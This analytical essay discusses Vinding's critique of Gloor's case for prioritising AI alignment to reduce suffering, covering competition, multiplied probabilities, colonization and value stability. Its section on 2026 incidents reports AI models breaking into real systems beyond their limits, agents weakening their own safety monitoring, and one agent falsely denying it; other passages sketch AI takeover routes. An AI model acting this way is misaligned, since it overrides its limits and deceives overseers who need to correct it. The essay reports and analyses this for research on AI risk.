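In *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, Vinding argues that nobody could solve the alignment problem precisely, even in principle. People disagree too sharply for any single set of goals to represent them all. For instance, some think the ideal future population is zero and others think it is enormous. One person's preferences aren't enough either, because a brain holds far too little information to settle every future dilemma. He compares the task to working out, from your brain today, what you will want for dinner in twenty years, when the choices include ingredients nobody has invented yet. He says we can hope for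 only rough rules and compromises, but that it still makes sense to work on making machines safe.

The two positions are compatible, since companies could make roughly obedient AI without solving the precise problem. But they are in tension on one point, because if what people want is as vague as the essay maintains, Go is a poor guide to how easily engineers can give an AI a goal.

Vinding was right that AI companies would work on alignment. OpenAI even uses it in advertising. *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch page for a 2026 model, calls the model the best aligned in the world. Tomasik predicted in 2014 that society would "pick up the slack" on AI safety as it became more prominent. In an early 2015 update, included on the Center on Long-Term Risk page, he reported that a wave of public discussion had arrived far sooner than he imagined. But he notes that the wave followed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*,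 so some of the effort Vinding expects by default may exist because worried people argued for it.

Market competition may also favour misaligned AI. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which firms use AI to produce both goods and more AI. Machines that distort production in favour of machines can displace those that serve the firms efficiently. Unless AI systems are perfectly transparent, no efficient outcome is stable in the model, and the only stable competitive outcome reduces consumption to catastrophic levels. The result is theoretical, and real firms can inspect and replace their software, though never with perfect transparency. It shows that competition between profit-seeking firms is not enough to guarantee alignment, even when every firm would prefer aligned machines.

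Vinding's worry about animals suggests that altruists could add most by working to make AI consider animals' welfare. Companies have a commercial reason to make AI that obeys their customers, but few customers would leave because an AI ignored the welfare of chickens.

### Rivals and misbehaving agents in 2026

The competition among AI companies has so far gone as Vinding expected. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. In September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same score on its index. Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November. Eight days later, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's latest model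 had roughly tied it. Epoch AI estimates that models anyone can download have trailed the leading models by an average of four months since January.

These comparisons can't include models that companies keep to themselves. A short lead would also matter more if progress sped up. If an intelligence explosion packed three years of progress into one, a company three months ahead would have a lead equal to nine months of progress at the old pace. If it packed ten years into one, the lead would equal two and a half years. So the close race is good evidence against a single winner at present, but weaker evidence about what would happen during an explosion.

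Competition makes it harder for one AI system to take over, but it also makes it more tempting to release a system before anyone understands it well. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Gloor warns that the closer the competition, the more reason teams have to give their AIs risky access to resources. Vinding quotes this passage but does not address it directly.

Several incidents in 2026 count against relying on ordinary development. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions said they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.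 It found no attempt at concealment. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

None of these incidents was an attempt to take over the world, and nothing in the accounts suggests that the agents had a supreme goal. They behaved more like stubborn workers than like Gloor's spam filter. But they did override limits that their makers cared about and had strong commercial reasons to protect. The incidents also bear on the dispute about first tries. As Vinding would expect, companies found these faults in systems that people could still correct. Yet the Claude models treated real systems as part of a test,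 and good test results are less reassuring if a model can't tell a test from real use, or acts as though it can't.

Vinding's question of whether alignment needs altruists remains open, because companies may fail at alignment for lack of good methods rather than staff or money. In that case, more funding from altruists would help only if it paid for ideas or outside scrutiny that the companies would not produce themselves.

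## Eight multiplied probabilities and the choice of priorities

Near the end of his critique, Vinding treats Gloor's argument as a chain of eight steps, each depending on the ones before it, and multiplies their probabilities to get the chance that the whole scenario comes true.

### The calculation

Vinding assigns one set of numbers to Gloor and another to himself, then tries two compromises.

| Step | Gloor's, as Vinding imagines them | Vinding's own | In between | Much closer to Gloor's |
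| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Product | 0.77 | 0.00000004 | 0.004 | 0.1 |

Vinding's own eight probabilities multiply to about one in 26 million. He argues that even readers who mostly side with Gloor will get a probability too low for this scenario to dominate all the others.

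Vinding says he picked the numbers more or less at random to illustrate the point, although their rough range reflects where he thinks he and Gloor stand on most of the arguments. He never names the eight steps. Gloor's essay has eight numbered sections, but the first mostly defines terms, so the sections don't match the steps. Without a list of the steps, readers can't check whether a particular number is reasonable or whether Vinding has counted the same doubt twice.

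The probabilities Vinding attributes to Gloor don't fit Gloor's hedges. Gloor calls the case for an intelligence explosion "speculative", so he is unlikely to put every step at 0.93 or higher. If one of the steps is a fast takeoff and Gloor gives it 0.5, his total drops from 0.77 to about 0.4. Vinding's own total of one in 26 million also looks too extreme. It is some 25,000 times lower than the one in a thousand he mentions earlier as an upper limit for an AI overpowering civilization. The two figures are compatible, since the earlier one is only a limit and the chain covers more, but nothing in the critique justifies such low odds.

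### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, calls what can go wrong here the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone splits an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a tiny one. Yudkowsky's example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by putting six stages at about 50% each. Trump won, which can't by itself refute a 2% forecast but helps to show the flaw. Anyone who had watched Trump get through five stages would have learned that the forecast's assumptions were wrong, and would have given him much better than even odds in the sixth.

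Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised the same objection to Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI. Carlsmith had multiplied six probabilities, ranging from 40% to 95%, to get a risk of about 5%.

Vinding's formula makes this mistake easy to make. He writes the third factor as P(C|B), the probability of C given B, but the calculation needs P(C|A,B), the probability of C given both earlier steps. This may only be shorthand, but with his own numbers, the difference can be large. Suppose a reader thinks Gloor's set and Vinding's set are equally likely to be right. This reader should give the first step 0.54, halfway between 0.98 and 0.1. If the first step comes true, the reader's confidence in Gloor's set should rise from 50% to about 91%. The second step should then get about 0.90, rather than the midpoint of 0.63.

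Multiplied across all eight steps, Gloor's probabilities give the scenario a 39% chance, about a hundred times the 0.4% from Vinding's middle estimates. Even a reader who gives Gloor's set only a 1% chance of being right should put the scenario at about 0.8%. The example assumes that if Vinding is wrong about one step, he is probably wrong about others. This seems likely because several of his doubts depend on the same belief, that machines improve gradually and through the efforts of the whole economy.

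The product is also very sensitive to changes that affect every step. Raising all eight probabilities from 0.5 to 0.85 increases the product from 0.004 to 0.27, and it is hard to say which probability is right for an unnamed step.

### Several routes

Multiplying probabilities along one chain leaves out other ways of reaching the same result. Vinding says the product can stand for either the chance that Gloor's argument is correct or the chance that the scenario happens, and he admits that these aren't strictly equivalent. Even if the argument fails, something else could bring about a similar outcome. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

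In 2018 Sotala argued for counting routes in this way in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, which he wrote for Gloor's institute. He agreed with critics that the usual takeover story has too many specific details, but he thought many of them were optional. An AI need not be better than people at everything if it is good enough at, for example, cyberwarfare, biological warfare or manipulating people. It need not escape either, because its owners might release it to keep up with competitors, or follow its advice so faithfully that it was in control anyway. It might also act before it was sure of winning, in case another AI moved first.

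Sotala's routes aren't independent, since they all require very capable AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such AI, and each of three routes then has a 50% chance. Each route has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is 17.5%, compared with 27% if the routes were independent.

These routes also have different outcomes. In one of Sotala's examples, companies and governments gradually hand their decisions to many AI systems until nobody can do without them. In another, several weak AIs rebel too early and cause terrible damage before people contain them. Both are good reasons to worry about AI, but neither ends with one system keeping one goal for a billion years. Someone who cares most about s-risks would also want to know which routes lead to vast suffering and which lead to many deaths but not to suffering on that scale.

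Vinding's calculation is a poor estimate of the danger from AI in general, but it is a fair warning about Gloor's narrower scenario, which does depend on several steps that must all happen. One system has to get far ahead, overpower everyone else, keep its goal, settle space and create minds that suffer there. For altruists to help, they also have to influence that system's goals in time and for the better. Gloor defends most of these steps one at a time but never estimates how likely they are together.

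### From probability to priority

An unlikely scenario can still deserve the most attention, because the value of working on it is roughly its probability, times the suffering at stake, times the share of that suffering that extra work would prevent. Gloor stresses the second factor in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He expects future suffering to follow a power law, with a few rare disasters accounting for most of it, much as a few very large wars account for most war deaths.

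Vinding replies that altruists might do more good by improving many futures with medium stakes, if those futures are likely enough and easier to influence. As an invented example, suppose a rogue AI scenario has a 1% chance and would involve 100 units of suffering, of which a certain donation would prevent 0.1%. The donation would prevent 0.001 units on average. If it instead went toward a group of milder futures with a 50% chance and 10 units at stake, it would only need to prevent 0.02% of the suffering to achieve the same result. The choice depends on the share of suffering the donation would prevent in each case, which neither Gloor nor Vinding estimates.

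This also weakens the conclusion Vinding draws from giving each step a probability of 0.75. He says the resulting 10% chance of Gloor's scenario would not justify letting it dominate, but 10% would be alarmingly high for an event of that size. The scenario could easily be the top priority if altruists had a good way to influence it.

### Human-driven colonization

Vinding's main alternative to the AI scenario is human-driven colonization, in which people use advanced technology to settle space. He thinks this is much more likely than colonization by a rogue AI and at least as dangerous. He argues that people could cause astronomical suffering in all the ways that Gloor lists for an AI. A race for growth between the US and China, for instance, might continue beyond Earth. Vinding also expects a kind of natural selection among settlers, in which those most eager to expand would do most of the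 expanding.

Gloor argued that AI would spread faster than people with less developed technology. Vinding asks why people's technology should be less developed. He imagines them with near-optimal software and spaceships close to the fastest possible, and expects colonization by people and by AI to approach the same physical limits fairly soon by cosmic standards. In a later post on "optimized futures", Vinding estimates that information processing could reach its limits within about 250 years if current growth rates continue. He thinks civilizations under human control and under AI control could both plausibly reach those limits.

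This is a good answer to Gloor's point about speed, but it makes the two scenarios harder to tell apart. People with near-optimal software would have extremely capable AI, and they would stay in charge only if it did what they wanted. Vinding's rival scenario therefore assumes that somebody makes AI reasonably obedient. He expects companies to do this. If they do, the amount of suffering will depend largely on what the people in charge care about.

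Human control of AI may not lead to less suffering. In his post on pausing AI, Vinding cites Brian Tomasik, who gives a 52% probability that human-controlled AI would result in less expected suffering than uncontrolled AI. If the stakes were equal either way, guaranteeing human control would be worth only 4% as much to Tomasik as to someone certain that it was better. Vinding concludes that preventing the worst human-controlled futures is about as urgent as preventing the worst AI-controlled ones.

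He doesn't show that the two are equal, and being unsure which is worse is a weak reason to treat them as equal. People who controlled a superintelligence would have the same power to cause suffering as a superintelligence acting on its own. The objection that a superintelligence could cause far more suffering than humanity therefore works only against futures in which people stay in charge without very advanced AI.

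Vinding suspects that our moral intuitions make a rogue AI takeover seem worse than it would be from the standpoint of reducing suffering. He adds that many prominent AI safety researchers want humanity to survive and stay in control. Their judgement that AI safety comes first may therefore be less relevant to people with other values.

### Whether values last

Gloor could accept much of this and still appeal to his "ultimate lever", the lasting influence that altruists would gain by shaping a superintelligence's goals.

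Vinding doubts that an AI's values would be so stable. He cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that values could drift even if every AI protected its own. When AIs compete, some gain influence and others lose it, so the values that govern the world shift towards those of the winners. This is a serious problem for Gloor if many AIs share power, but much less of one if a single AI rules without rivals, which is the case he has in mind. Gloor's case for influencing the future through AI therefore depends heavily on a takeover by a single system, which Vinding finds very implausible.

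Hanson's argument is also a problem for Vinding. If competition can displace values that AIs deliberately protect, it can surely displace the values altruists spread among people. Gloor means something close to this when he says that altruists' achievements will "dilute". Vinding points out that ideas such as Christianity, Islam, liberalism and communism mattered as much as technologies did in the past. Christianity and Islam have lasted well over a thousand years, but Gloor is thinking of millions or billions of years.

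The chance that civilization has died out rises with time, so part of Vinding's answer is to discount long-term influence somewhat and choose actions that look good in both the short and the long term. Promoting concern for suffering is one of his examples and also one of Gloor's proposals, so the dispute has little effect on what altruists should do about this part of the agenda.

### Wider moral concern or better alignment

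Supporters of moral circle expansion want to extend moral concern to neglected beings, including farmed animals and possible digital minds. Some effective altruists argue that this should come before alignment. If alignment mainly prevents extinction, they say, its value is the difference between no future and whatever future people would build, while wider moral concern could make the difference between a terrible future and an excellent one. If the best and worst futures are equally far from zero value, the second difference is twice as large. They concede that technical research may be more tractable than social change, and that the comparison relies heavily on intuition.

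If only suffering matters, preventing extinction has no clear benefit and could do harm, because an empty future contains no suffering. The case for wider moral concern is therefore stronger for someone who holds this view than for most effective altruists.

Gloor notes, however, that if researchers can't get human values into an AI, people's values may have no effect on its goals, in which case widening their moral concern would not help. He therefore suggests concentrating on groups likely to control those goals. Alignment research makes moral persuasion more valuable in this respect by giving people's values a way to influence what AI does.

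jonleighton and david-veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, worry about the opposite outcome, in which alignment succeeds too soon. They argue that aligning powerful AI with current values could amplify today's moral blind spots and make them permanent. This is close to Vinding's old worry about AI that serves a society with factory farms. The connection is partly personal, as David Veldran recently joined the team at the Center for Reducing Suffering (2025), which Vinding founded with Tobias Baumann.

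People who don't put suffering first have also begun to look beyond survival. *Better Futures*, by the philosopher William MacAskill (2025), explores how to improve the futures in which humanity survives, alongside the more common aim of preventing extinction or an AI takeover. MacAskill wants a truly great future, so he may not agree with Vinding about what to improve.

### Vinding's later views and recent work

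Four years after the critique, Vinding (2022), in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, returned to the inference from "AI will dominate the future" to "altruists should prepare for a fast takeoff". He observed that AI could dominate in many ways. For example, brain emulations might hold power, or people might gradually modify their own brains until most of their intelligence was artificial. Power could be shared, as in a democracy, or close to absolute.

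He also questioned whether fast scenarios should get more attention because their stakes are higher. Values could become locked in during slow growth too, and altruists might then have a better chance of succeeding and of avoiding accidental harm. Anyone hoping to influence a single dominant system must guess which system it will be. AI companies have held only short leads since 2023, which suggests that guessing correctly would be hard.

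Besides work on values and institutions, Vinding recommended building "flexible resources", such as money and a larger movement, which altruists could use once they knew more. The advice to save is weaker than it was in 2022. He doubted sudden change partly because of trends in hardware and economic growth, and AI has since advanced much faster than the economy. Saved money is of little use if the important decisions are made before it is spent.

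By 2024 Vinding was himself recommending "worst-case AI safety", which aims to prevent the very worst outcomes even if other safety efforts fail. In his post on pausing AI, he lists it among the activities he finds more promising than campaigning for a pause. He also doubts that any realistic pause would clearly do good.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, Gloor's old institute, has meanwhile moved towards studying the kind of world Vinding expects. Its *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* says that solving alignment seems neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes research mostly on conflict and cooperation between powerful AI systems, which would hardly matter if one system had no rivals.

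Part of this research is on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how agents bargain that leave no party worse off, however the bargaining goes. For instance, two AIs might agree that if talks broke down, they would settle their dispute by a simulated war instead of a real one. The centre is drafting proposals for AI companies and studying how attempts to promote such agreements could undermine them.

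The centre also studies how language models acquire malicious personas. Its staff helped show that training a model on narrow examples of bad behaviour can make it malicious much more generally. They are also investigating whether training on zero-sum games makes models spiteful. They worry more about a spiteful AI than an indifferent one like Gloor's spam filter, because a spiteful AI might cause suffering on purpose.

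Taylor and Cook wrote in *2025 Plans* (2025) that many promising technical ways to reduce s-risks involve working with AI companies, government AI safety institutes and the wider safety community. Vinding's answer to Gloor, that altruists should ask what they can add to work others will do anyway, also applies here. Companies have good commercial reasons to stop their models from turning malicious, but less reason to plan for threats between rival AIs.

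Vinding's own organization, the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), has kept a broader focus. Its *Strategic plan* says it exists partly because research on the long-term future mostly concerns existential risk or AI safety and has often neglected suffering. *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) lists a fellowship, research on s-risks and Vinding's book *Compassionate Purpose* among its aims for 2026, but no project specifically about AI. In August 2025 Vinding also proposed a virtue-based approach to reducing suffering in the face of "long-term cluelessness", the worry that nobody can tell whether an action will make the distant future better or worse. If that worry is justified, it counts against any confident ranking, including one that puts human-driven colonization above rogue AI.

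The Center for Reducing Suffering plans to do more work on AI in 2027. In a notice published alongside its *Essay contest* on space expansion, it announced a working group on s-risks and AI governance, starting in January. The centre also hopes to raise $100,000 to hire up to two researchers in AI or space governance.
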